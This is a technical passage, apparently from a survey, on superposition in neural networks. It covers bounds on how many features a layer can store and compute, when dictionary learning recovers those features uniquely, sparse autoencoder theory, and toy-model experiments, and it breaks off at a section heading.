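To derive the bound, we can arrange all the dot products in a matrix with m rows and m columns. Each diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal adds up to m. The matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along certain axes, also add up to m. At most n of them differ from zero, because the directions lie in n dimensions. The squares of all the entries have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues. This sum is at least m²/n, the value it takes when n eigenvalues equal m/n each. Subtracting the squared diagonal entries, which add up to m, leaves at least m(m − n)/n for the squares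 of the other m(m − 1) entries. The largest of these squares is at least their average, which gives the bound.

For three directions in a plane, the Welch bound is 1/2, exactly the overlap of directions 120 degrees apart. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it is √(9,000/9,999,000), or about 0.03, an angle of about 88 degrees. For a billion features in the same 1,000 dimensions, it stays below 0.032. The bound therefore puts hardly any limit on the number of features.

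The number of features active at once limits a layer, because small overlaps between their directions add up. Suppose every pair of directions has an overlap of magnitude 0.03 and active features have the value 1. With 20 active, interference can raise the reading of an absent feature to 0.6 and lower the reading of a present one to 0.43. In this worst case, no threshold separates present features from absent ones.

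### The width a layer needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a layer needs for linear decoding of m features. Their decoder estimates each feature with a fixed weighted sum, which must come within ε of the feature's true value on every input with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary.

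The proof that this width is enough adds up the overlaps. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features cause an error of less than ε. Random directions have overlaps this small with high probability once n reaches (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ten active features, an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 1 percent, a million features need about 25,800 dimensions and a billion need about 36,800. However, 10,000 features need about 18,400, which is more than one dimension each. Better arrangements might need fewer, but this guarantee saves dimensions only when the number of features is large.

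The proof of the lower limit uses a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each feature's weighted sum responds to each other feature. The matrix has rank at most n, but a matrix close to the identity must have a high rank. Therefore, if n is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair with strong interference. By a counting argument, some weighted sum then interferes with at least 2k features. At least k of these interfere in the same direction, and an input on which exactly k of them are active makes the error exceed ε.

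Sparse optimisation can work with fewer dimensions than a linear decoder. Among all the feature values that would produce the recorded activation, it picks the set with the smallest sum of absolute values. Results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that this recovers every combination of up to k features exactly at a width proportional to k log(m/k), provided that any sum of a few feature directions has roughly the length it would have if they were perpendicular. Suitable random directions meet this condition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the required width by roughly 100 for a linear decoder but only about 10 for sparse optimisation.

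These results concern different decoders, so they do not conflict. A linear decoder uses the same weighted sum for French whatever else is in the text, so it has to tolerate interference from the dog feature. Sparse optimisation looks for a set of features that together explain the activation. Once that set includes the dog feature, the method no longer counts that feature's contribution as French.

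The k² limit still applies after adding a constant and a ReLU to the weighted sum. Garg and colleagues proved this for features that are either present or absent. A function like ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the weighted sum is sometimes higher without the feature than with it, a threshold on the output can't separate the two cases either. The ReLU in the two-feature example improved the estimated values, but a threshold on h would already have separated the same inputs.

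The k² limit also depends on requiring that the decoder never fail. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, required only that it succeed with high probability for any one set of active features when the directions are random. Interference from different features then partly cancels, and a width proportional to k log m is enough. In the example with a million features and ten active, Vompa's formula without noise gives about 1,500 dimensions instead of 25,800. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, failure rates were close to those predicted by a related approximation when failures were rare. However, real features are not spread at random, and a combination that is rare under random sampling may be common in text.

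A layer could achieve these widths if someone designed it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives some evidence that training can reach a similar limit. In its small trained models, the width at which all features were represented grew with the number of active features in the same way as the compressed-sensing bound does.

### What the network can read and what an investigator can read

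A neuron in the next layer computes one weighted sum and applies a function such as ReLU, so the limits on linear decoding apply to it. An investigator can run sparse optimisation on the same activation and may recover values that the next layer cannot extract in a single step. Such values would be features only in the broad sense, unless later layers together extract them.

Conversely, a language model could use features packed too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to read. Vompa points out that the autoencoder's encoder is a weighted sum followed by a simple function, whereas a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out a repeated decoding procedure over several layers. This argument shows that networks are capable of such decoding, but not that trained ones do it. Vompa's remedy is an autoencoder that works on activations and repeatedly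 corrects its own estimates.

The direction that represents a feature can differ from the direction along which a decoder reads it. Suppose a layer represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. A neuron with weights (1, −0.58) receives 1 from "cat" and 0 from "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference even though the two feature directions are not perpendicular. Garg and colleagues proved that, in extreme cases, all the representing directions can be nearly parallel while linear decoding still works. This requires long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, the representing and reading directions for each feature nearly coincide.

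The reading direction matters for the argument about weights because it belongs to the next layer. Recordings of one layer may reveal the direction that represents "cat", but the next layer's weights show how the network reads it.

### When recordings determine the directions

So far we have assumed that the feature directions are known. With recordings alone, one has to find both the directions and the feature values, a task called dictionary learning. Some ambiguity in the answer is harmless, since the features can come in any order and one can double the length of a feature's direction if one halves the feature's values. It matters more whether a quite different set of directions could explain the recordings equally well.

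*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that, under two conditions, only one dictionary of m features can explain the samples with at most k features active in each, apart from changes in order and scale. No two combinations of up to k features may produce the same activation, and the samples must be diverse enough. A well-chosen set of k × C² samples is sufficient, where C is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. For ten features with two active, that is 4,050 samples. For 10,000 features with 20 active, the number of samples has 125 digits. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

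Recordings from a real network also contain noise. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data. If a dictionary explains the noisy data almost as well as the true one, its directions must lie close to the true directions. Part of this guarantee still holds if the learned dictionary has more entries than the true one.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, removed the assumption that the investigator knows the number of features and how many are active. They assume that

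- each activation is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions with non-negative strengths,
- no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, and
- every set of K features occurs together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely.

Then no other dictionary that meets the second condition can explain all the activations with fewer than K active entries per input. A dictionary with fewer entries in total must use at least 2K of them on some input. A larger dictionary can still fit the activations, for instance by including extra entries that are never active.

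The last assumption is very demanding, because with 10,000 features and K = 20 there are about 10⁶¹ possible sets of features, and no collection of text contains them all. A second theorem by Peng and colleagues requires less. Whenever one feature is active, each of the others must be absent with at least some fixed probability, and the strengths of active features must vary freely. A dictionary that is too small to hold every feature, but nearly optimal for its size, will then recover the features whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank², so that the hundredth feature is a ten-thousandth as common as the first, a dictionary with 10,000 entries is guaranteed to recover about the 100 most common features, up to that constant. In simulations it recovered a much larger share.

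All these theorems assume that activations are sums of feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. It assumes that hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, generate the data through a process that can be reversed. If a network trained to classify the data reaches the best possible solution, and every variable matters for its task, then its activations depend linearly on the variables. Sparse coding can then separate the variables if few are active at once. In a test on an image model, the activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball were similar to the sum of the activations for each alone, and ten further examples supported the pattern. But no real network is known to reach the best possible solution, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of such variables is controversial.

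### What training a sparse autoencoder can guarantee

The uniqueness theorems are about dictionaries that explain the data with few active entries. The dictionary that minimises a sparse autoencoder's loss need not be the unique dictionary in those theorems.

Cui and colleagues analysed a simplified sparse autoencoder that uses the same directions for reading and rebuilding, with no added constants and no penalty on active latents. They proved that the true directions minimise its loss if the features that share dimensions form opposed pairs or regular polygons. But the latents can still have the wrong values. In one example, two features in opposite directions have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and the autoencoder returns 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues proved full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every input has at most one active feature. In that limit, they showed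 that the solution is unique if the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as features. In their test with 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions, latents responded to fewer features each as the features became sparser, as the theory predicts.

Their examples are weaker evidence for weight-based methods than they seem. Two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions produce the same activation as strengths of 0.2 and 0, so the original strengths can't be recovered from the activation. Knowing the next layer's weights would not help, because that layer receives only the activation.

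In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) studied features so rare that the loss depends almost entirely on inputs with a single active feature. They proved that the loss is then zero for any dictionary that rebuilds each feature correctly on its own. Many dictionaries do this, including some that contain none of the true feature directions.

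A two-feature case shows how the loss can be zero even though each latent responds to both features. Suppose French is the direction (1, 0) and dogs is (0, 1), and two latents are the activation's dot products with (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). For a French text with activation (1, 0), the latents are 1 and 0.5. If their rebuilding directions are (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3), the result is exactly (1, 0). The same works for dogs and for any mixture of the two. A rule that allows only one active latent at a time would exclude this solution, and a penalty on the latents' values would add to its loss. The loss that Tang and colleagues analysed has no such penalty and leaves sparsity to the function that computes the latents.

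Training can also stop before it reaches zero loss. In one example, a single latent responds to both of two perpendicular features and rebuilds each as the point halfway between them, while another latent never becomes active. Small changes to only the reading directions or only the rebuilding directions do not reduce the loss.

Tang and colleagues tested several methods on artificial activations with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, about ten of them active at a time. A sparse autoencoder that keeps only the largest latents recovered 84.9 percent of the feature directions, so it found a mostly good solution even though bad ones exist. A version with ReLU recovered none at the same standard. A transcoder recovered 23.6 percent, which suggests that learning from a layer's outputs as well as its inputs is not enough to avoid the problem. However, the score compares reading directions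 with the true representing directions, and these can differ even when a latent tracks its feature correctly. Fixing some of the sparse autoencoder's latents to known features raised its recovery from 84.9 to 87.6 percent on the remaining features. This required knowing some features in advance but did not involve the network's weights.

### When the weights could add something

The theorems imply that recordings can determine how a layer represents features if the features are sparse, vary freely and have directions that don't nearly cancel. This would undermine the second premise of the argument for weights, that recordings do not settle which features a network uses, if the premise were about feature directions in general. But it is about the features the network uses, and a dictionary can be unique without containing those.

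In the example of ten colours and ten shapes, the dictionary with 100 combinations needs one active entry per picture. It satisfies the assumptions of the first theorem by Peng and colleagues with K = 1, so no smaller dictionary can match its sparsity. The dictionary with 20 separate colours and shapes needs two active entries, exactly the doubling that the theorem allows. If the next layer uses colour and shape only separately, the theorem singles out the wrong dictionary. More varied data could reveal the error. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, the activations for red squares would fill part of a plane instead of lying at one point, and a single "red square" direction could no longer reconstruct them.

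Varying the strengths helps less when one feature implies another. For example, every text about elephants is also about animals. Peng and colleagues show that one can then subtract any positive multiple of the animal direction from the elephant direction and compensate by raising the animal value whenever an elephant is present. The activations stay the same, and both features are active on the same inputs as before. Recorded activations can therefore show when each feature is active without determining its direction.

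The choice of feature directions affects the virtual weights. Suppose a neuron has a virtual weight of 1 from "animal" and 0 from "elephant". If we subtract half the animal direction from the elephant direction, the virtual weight from "elephant" becomes −0.5. Both descriptions predict the neuron's input correctly, but only the first shows that elephants have no effect on it beyond that of being animals. The next layer's weights give a reason to prefer the first description, provided that most neurons' weights support the same choice.

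A gradient would provide the same reason, because it reveals the same weights. Shi and colleagues also report a 2026 theorem by Liu about functions that add up many responses, each depending on the input along one direction. Under certain conditions, someone who can choose inputs and observe noisy outputs can recover these directions, even if they outnumber the dimensions. In that setting, querying the system replaces access to its weights. No theorem described here shows that the weights are the only source of the missing information.

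## Theory: computing with features that share neurons

A network computes new features from old ones, as well as storing features and reading them back. The standard test case is the AND of two features that are each either present (1) or absent (0). For example, "French and about dogs" is 1 if a text has both properties and 0 otherwise.

A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two features by adding them to a constant of −1, called the bias, as in the red-octagon example. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so a network that computes many ANDs has to make them share neurons.

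### Why computing costs more than storing

Storing features takes few neurons because absent features cause no interference. If ten of a million features are active, the other 999,990 contribute nothing to the activation. But the weights that compute with those 999,990 features still act on every input, and they pass on any noise that reaches them.

*Circuits in Superposition 2*, an online post that corrects the error calculations in the earlier *Circuits in Superposition*, calculates how much noise sharing neurons adds. It combines T small networks, called circuits, into one large network with D neurons per layer. Each circuit has d neurons per layer, and Td is larger than D, so the circuits have to share neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input. In the first layer, a little of the active circuits' signal leaks into the inactive ones. In the second layer, the inactive circuits'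 weights pass some of it back to the active circuits as noise. The noise is about √(zT) × d/D times as large as the signal, so it grows with the total number of circuits even if few are active.

With D = 10,000, d = 10 and one active circuit, 10,000 circuits produce noise of about 0.1, up to a constant factor. A million circuits produce noise of about 1, as large as the signal. To keep the noise small, Td² must stay well below D². Td² is the number of weights per layer in all the circuits together, and D² is the number in the large network, so the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network has. Doubling D allows about four times as many circuits, but the number of features that can be stored grows much faster. In the bounds of Garg and colleagues, the width is proportional to the logarithm of the number of features, so doubling the width roughly squares that number.

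Even this capacity requires the network to suppress noise. In the post's construction, ReLU sets neurons that belong only to inactive circuits to zero, so noise can pass only through the neurons of active circuits. Each circuit must therefore use a small fraction of the neurons. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the scheme with hand-coded weights, and it worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. Sharing also requires Td to exceed D, and together these conditions mean the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. The networks that fit on the experimenter's laptop left little room for superposition.

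### Every AND from shared neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that one layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of m features with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided that few features are active at once. Their construction has three steps:

1. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from each feature with a small probability p, chosen at random, and a weight of 0 otherwise.
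2. Each neuron has a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active features it receives, minus 1, or 0 if it receives none.
3. To read "French and dogs", one averages the outputs of all neurons that receive both French and dogs.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and p is 0.1. Each feature then reaches about 1,000 neurons, and French and dogs share about 100. About 10 of these 100 also receive code, and about one receives both code and poetry. The average over the 100 shared neurons depends on the active features as follows:

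| Active features | Outputs of the 100 shared neurons | Reading of "French and dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| French | all 0 | 0 |
| French, dogs | all 1 | 1 |
| French, code | about 10 are 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 |
| code, poetry | about one is 1, the rest 0 | 0.01 |
| French, dogs, code | about 90 are 1, about 10 are 2 | 1.1 |

A threshold at 0.5 gives the right answer in every row. Each neuron is polysemantic and takes part in a huge number of ANDs, but two pairs rarely share many neurons. Averaging therefore keeps the signal and reduces the errors.

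If at most two features are active at a time, these 10,000 neurons can compute the AND of every pair of 100,000 features, or about 5 billion ANDs. Using a separate neuron for each AND would take 5 billion neurons. The network would misread "French and dogs" as true when only French and code are active only if code connects to at least half of the neurons that French and dogs share. For any three given features, the probability of this is at most 0.996 to the power of 10,000, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose the three features, so the chance of any such error is below 1 percent. Errors on inputs like "code, poetry" are far less likely.

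The error grows with the number of active features. If French is active with nine features other than dogs, each of the nine adds about 0.1 to the reading for "French and dogs", which comes to 0.9 instead of 0. Lowering p reduces this error, but then each pair shares fewer neurons, so the layer needs more neurons. Hänni and colleagues set p to log² m/√n for a layer with n neurons. They proved that, for a fixed number of active features, a width proportional to log⁸ m/ε² keeps every reading within ε of the true value.

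This result is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as m grows without limit. A power of a logarithm eventually falls far below the number of pairs, but m may have to be very large first. With logarithms to base 2, log⁸ m is about 97 million for 1,000 features, almost 200 times the number of pairs. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put it at about 25 billion. There are 500 billion pairs, so the formula saves neurons only if ε is not too small. At ε = 0.1 it already gives 2.5 trillion. A commenter on *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the post that first presented the construction, noticed that for 100 features and 100 neurons the formula for p gives 2.12, which can't be a probability. The 10,000-neuron example shows that the construction can work at smaller widths, but only for two active features. The theorem also covers only features that are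 present or absent, and it doesn't show that training would find such weights. Evidence on that has to come from trained networks, such as the one in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), which learned all 100 features of its task with fewer neurons than features.

### Inputs in superposition and several layers

So far, every feature has had its own input. If the inputs are in superposition, each neuron must read its features along overlapping directions, and the interference from all of them adds up. Hänni and colleagues' theorem gives a width proportional to √m/ε² for this case, ignoring logarithmic factors, although their abstract gives m^(2/3).

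Repeating the computation over many layers would let errors build up, so Hänni and colleagues alternate it with correction layers. A correction layer writes each feature onto a random set of neurons and rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number, which erases small errors. For a fixed number of active features, the required width is then proportional to m^(2/3), and the network is correct on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this deep version as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

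If every AND has its own neuron, the stored activation can be much narrower. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions it needs when the feature directions are random. For ten active features out of a million, their leading-order formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions. The lower figure assumes that the thresholds are the best possible and that all outputs need only be right with high probability. The higher figure assumes that every threshold is 1.5 and that the expected number of errors must tend to zero. Both are close to the 1,500 dimensions that Vompa's formula gives for reading the features themselves. A narrow activation is therefore enough to compute all the ANDs, but this method needs 500 billion neurons, each with its own weights.

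### Counting the weights

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on computing with features that share neurons. In their task, a network must output q chosen ANDs in a given order. The architecture stays the same for every order, so only the weights can determine which order the network produces.

Three ANDs can be arranged in six orders. Two bits have only four settings, so the weights need at least three bits to distinguish them. In general, q ANDs have q! orders, where q! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to q, and for almost all of these orders the weights need at least log₂(q!) bits. This minimum grows in proportion to q log q and is about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs.

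If a network has a fixed number of layers with n neurons each, and each weight has a fixed number of bits, the total number of bits is proportional to n². So q log q can be at most proportional to n², which limits q to the order of n²/log n. For example, a matrix connecting 10,000 neurons to 10,000 others has 100 million weights. At 8 bits each, that is 800 million bits, enough to specify any ordering of about 34 million ANDs.

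The limit still applies if the network makes some mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on q inputs, one for each AND, with only that AND's two features active. They need these inputs because most pairs of active features make none of the chosen ANDs true, so a network that always outputs zeros would be right on most pairs. If the network is correct on more than half of the q test inputs, the number of bits must still grow as q log q.

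The limit depends on several conditions:

- The same architecture must be able to compute the whole family of functions. One particular function may need far fewer bits, for instance if its ANDs follow a simple pattern.
- The order of the outputs matters. If the network only has to compute the right set of ANDs, and the set contains at most half of all pairs, the number of bits must still grow at least in proportion to q. The limit on q is then of order n² instead of n²/log n.
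- The number of layers and the precision of the weights stay fixed as the network grows. Real networks also become deeper.

It does not depend on the activation function or on whether the inputs and outputs are in superposition.

A trained language model computes one function, so the theorem doesn't directly limit it. Adler and Shavit suggest that training the same architecture on differently shuffled texts might produce enough different functions for a similar bound to apply, but they don't prove this.

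They also built networks that come close to the limit. When at most two inputs are active, a constant multiple of √q log q neurons is enough to compute any list of q ANDs without error. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, and the weights send both of its inputs to that set. The network averages over each set, removes the remaining noise with a threshold and puts the results back into superposition for the next layer to use. An input that takes part in many ANDs would send its signal to too many of these sets, so it gets its own reusable set instead, as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. Allowing v active features multiplies the required width by a factor proportional to v2ᵛ log m. At v = 10, v2ᵛ is 10,240, so the construction is efficient only for very sparse features.

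### Five billion ANDs or 34 million

The two results seem to conflict, but they differ mainly because the tasks are different. In one example, 10,000 neurons computed 5 billion ANDs, while in the other, one matrix of weights between 10,000 neurons could handle only about 34 million. The first example also had more weights, because its 100,000 inputs were not in superposition.

Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair of features. There is only one such set, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute, and random weights are good enough. The information about particular ANDs is in the readout: reading "French and dogs" requires knowing which 100 neurons to average, and the layer's width doesn't measure this information. *Compressed Computation* (2025) treats the readout as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers that need many of the ANDs. If a later layer used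 34 million chosen ANDs in a definite order, its weights would have to contain that choice.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the limit with the deep construction of Hänni and colleagues, whose capacity grows as n^1.5 rather than nearly as n². It attributes the higher capacity of Adler and Shavit's networks to the threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact outputs alone can't explain the differences between the published bounds, because a threshold also turns any reading with an error below one half into an exact one. They give more weight to the difference between computing one fixed set of ANDs and being able to compute any ordered list of ANDs.

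### What the limit implies for interpretation

Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of weights is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. The width of the activations is a poor estimate, because a narrow layer can store an enormous number of features. This is a reason to study the weights, since they encode what the network computes, and this information takes up most of their capacity when the network computes nearly as many features as it can.

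In the theorem's proof, one person sends another the weights, and the receiver identifies the function by running the network on the test inputs and comparing the outputs with those of every possible function. If the weights had too few bits, this procedure would compress arbitrary messages below their minimum length, which is impossible. The receiver needs the weights only to run the network. But the receiver also knows every possible function and which inputs to try, whereas someone interpreting a language model knows neither. So the theorem supports the claim that weights contain the relevant information, but it doesn't rule out finding that information through experiments on the running network.

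The limit may also help researchers choose a dictionary's size. Hänni and colleagues suggest that a layer with n dimensions can store and compute with roughly n² features, and they recommend dictionaries that grow at this rate. For 4,000 dimensions, this would mean about 16 million latents. But Shi and colleagues point out that the estimate is informal and not a theorem.

### Readable ANDs in random networks

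Hänni and colleagues also proved that ANDs can be read from a layer even if its connections are neither specially chosen nor trained. They drew every neuron's weights at random from a bell curve centered on zero and used no biases. To read "French and dogs", they add the outputs of neurons whose weights from French and dogs have the same sign, subtract the outputs of the others, and rescale the result.

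Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1. If only French is active, the neurons in both groups output 0.40 on average, because the sign of the dog weight doesn't affect the output, so the reading is about zero. If both features are active, neurons whose two weights have the same sign output 0.80 on average, since half of them receive two positive contributions. In the other group the contributions partly cancel, and the average is only 0.33. The difference of 0.47 between the groups indicates that French AND dog is true.

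With 10,000 neurons and two active features, the random error in a reading is at most about 4 percent of the value for a true AND. A threshold halfway between true and false will then almost certainly give the right answer for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features. For inputs in superposition, the theorem allows the number of features to be any fixed power of the width. More active features again require more neurons.

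*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* reports an early experiment that agrees with the theorem. The researchers trained a network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons to make all pairwise ANDs readable, and another for XOR, which is true if exactly one of two features is present. They then replaced the first layer with new random weights, froze it, and trained only the readout. The errors were similarly small. The researchers called this weak evidence because they had no good standard for how small an error should be. For ANDs, subtracting 0.25 from half the sum of the two inputs gives an answer that is never off by more than 0.25, without using any neurons, though no linear formula is this accurate for XOR.

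The untrained random layer represents 499,500 readable ANDs in 10,000 dimensions, so in the broad sense of "feature" it has about fifty times as many features as dimensions. A long list of readable properties in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training produced superposition. The superposition hypothesis makes a more interesting claim if it counts only features that the network uses.

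Hänni and colleagues give a similar warning about probes and sparse autoencoders. They suggest that probes can read information a model doesn't use, and that this might explain why Marks found that probes could read XORs of arbitrary concepts from language models.

The next layer's weights or gradients help show whether the network uses a readable AND. A neuron that reads "French and dogs" directly from the random layer must have weights that tend to be positive for the first group of neurons and negative for the second. But the reading directions of the 499,500 ANDs overlap, so a neuron that uses only one AND will also have interference weights from many others.

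## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

Training might never find weights like those that Hänni and colleagues or Adler and Shavit constructed. This is hard to check in large models because nobody has a list of their features, so researchers train small networks on artificial data built from features they have chosen.

### The toy model of 2022

Elhage and colleagues designed the experiment that most later work builds on. The input x is a list of n feature values, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

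h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying the activation h by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each direction. Adding the bias b and applying the ReLU turns these dot products into estimates of the features' values. The loss multiplies the squared error of each estimate by the feature's importance, a number that stands for how much the feature would help a real network with its task.

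With five features of different importance and only two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

| How often each feature is zero | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| never | the two most important features in perpendicular directions, the other three dropped |
| 80 percent of inputs | the four most important features in two opposite pairs, the fifth dropped |
| 90 percent of inputs | all five features, arranged as a pentagon |

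A version without the ReLU never used superposition. It kept the m most important features, however sparse the data were. For such a linear network the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is a feature's importance, wᵢ is its direction, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. In a linear network, an extra feature always costs at least as much in interference as it saves.

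The ReLU changes the balance because with it, two features with opposite directions interfere only when both are active. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also raises its neighbours' readings by about 0.31 times its own value. The network learns a slightly negative bias that removes part of this interference. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading, so the network lengthens its directions to compensate.

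### Dropped, shared and dedicated dimensions

To see when a network stores a feature, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often the features were active from every input to 1 percent of inputs. The network dropped the second feature, stored both features in opposite directions, or gave the second feature the whole dimension. The switches between these outcomes looked abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues called them phase changes.

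Extending the earlier two-feature calculation to unequal importance shows roughly where the boundaries lie. If the importances are 1 and I, and each feature is active with probability p, the loss is Ip from dropping the second feature, p from dropping the first, and (1 + I)p² from sharing the dimension. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing gives the lowest loss only when p is below 1/11, compared with 1/2 for equal importance. Otherwise the more important feature gets the dimension to itself.

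In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of the model without biases and found a fourth outcome. When both features are important and often active, the network can give both a weight of about 0.71 and fail to distinguish them. He also found that one of the transitions is gradual, which explains a blurry region in the original diagram.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained the outcomes as the division of a limited budget. They define the capacity of a feature as

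Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes the feature itself. It is 1 for a feature that is perpendicular to all others. For French, dogs and code at 120 degrees to each other, it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each. The capacities of all features can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

The best allocation depends on how much the loss falls when a feature gets a little more capacity. If this benefit shrinks as the feature's capacity grows, the loss is lowest when all partly represented features would benefit equally from a little more. A feature that would benefit less than this even at zero capacity gets none, and one that would benefit more than this even at full capacity gets its own dimension. If the benefit grows with capacity instead, every feature gets either a whole dimension or none, so there is no superposition.

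Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features. The shape of the benefit curve there depends on kurtosis, which for a feature with mean zero is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average square. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is higher. A feature that is 1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it can share dimensions only if it is active on fewer than a third of inputs. A feature that is usually small and occasionally very large would also have a kurtosis above 3, even if it were never exactly zero.

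Their formulas also show how important a feature must be for the network to represent it at all, and how important it must be to get its own dimension. Suppose a network has three neurons and six features, each active on a tenth of inputs, and five of the features are equally important. The network drops the sixth feature if it is less than about a third as important as each of the others, and gives it its own dimension if it is at least 1.9 times as important.

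### Polygons and partial representation

Elhage and colleagues had already used the same measure under the name "feature dimensionality". In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, its values clustered at a few fractions: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a three-dimensional figure with eight corners. These groups lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups did not interfere with each other. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks tended to arrange features in opposite pairs, which allowed 60 features to fit into 30 dimensions. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when individual features jumped from one fraction to another.

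Elhage and colleagues suspected that the polygons were partly a peculiarity of this network. Scherlis and colleagues confirmed that they depend on the network's design. In the network that sums squares, the represented features form one large group instead of many small ones. Researchers at Redwood Research replicated the 2022 experiments and found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

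Later work used inputs with many active features instead of a handful. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (September 2026), Guo, Liu and Gore trained the 2022 network on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Although all features were equally important and equally frequent, narrow networks represented one group with directions of nearly equal length and dropped the other, leaving its directions with almost zero length.

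As the width increased, the share of features represented grew continuously until it reached 100 percent at a critical width. This width is proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active. For 50 active features out of 10,000, that is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. The represented features outnumbered the dimensions both below and above the critical width, so a layer can be in superposition and still leave out most of the features in its data. No method of reading that layer's activations or weights could find the missing features.

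Well below the critical width, the loss comes mainly from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to the number of active features and hardly depends on width. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, so doubling the width halves it, while doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it. If some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and needs a larger width to represent all the features.

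### Features that occur together

The experiments so far used independent features, unlike those of real text. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always occur together and on features that never do. When there was room, the networks placed features that occur together in perpendicular directions. With less room they put them side by side, and with still less they merged them. They tended to give features that never occur together opposite directions, where interference does no harm.

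In one experiment, six features formed three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together, but with independent strengths. When the pairs were rarely active, the six directions formed a hexagon with paired features next to each other. As the pairs became active more often, the two directions in each pair moved closer until they merged into one, which carried only the sum of the two strengths. The network then no longer represented the six features separately, so correlation can reduce superposition as well as affect how features are arranged.

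Prieto and colleagues studied cases in which the overlap itself is useful. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always have the same value a, and the dot product of their directions is 0.5. Each reading is then 1.5a plus interference from unrelated features. Multiplying the reading by 2/3 reduces 1.5a to the correct value, a, and shrinks the interference by a third. According to Shi and colleagues, networks in these experiments formed clusters and circles when dimensions were scarce or when training penalised large weights. Researchers have reported similar arrangements in language models.

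This revises the 2022 account, in which interference was mainly harmful and the network had to filter it out. It also makes results from dictionaries harder to judge. If a method returns one direction for "December" and "Christmas" together, the method may have failed to separate them, or the network may have merged them.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of neurons

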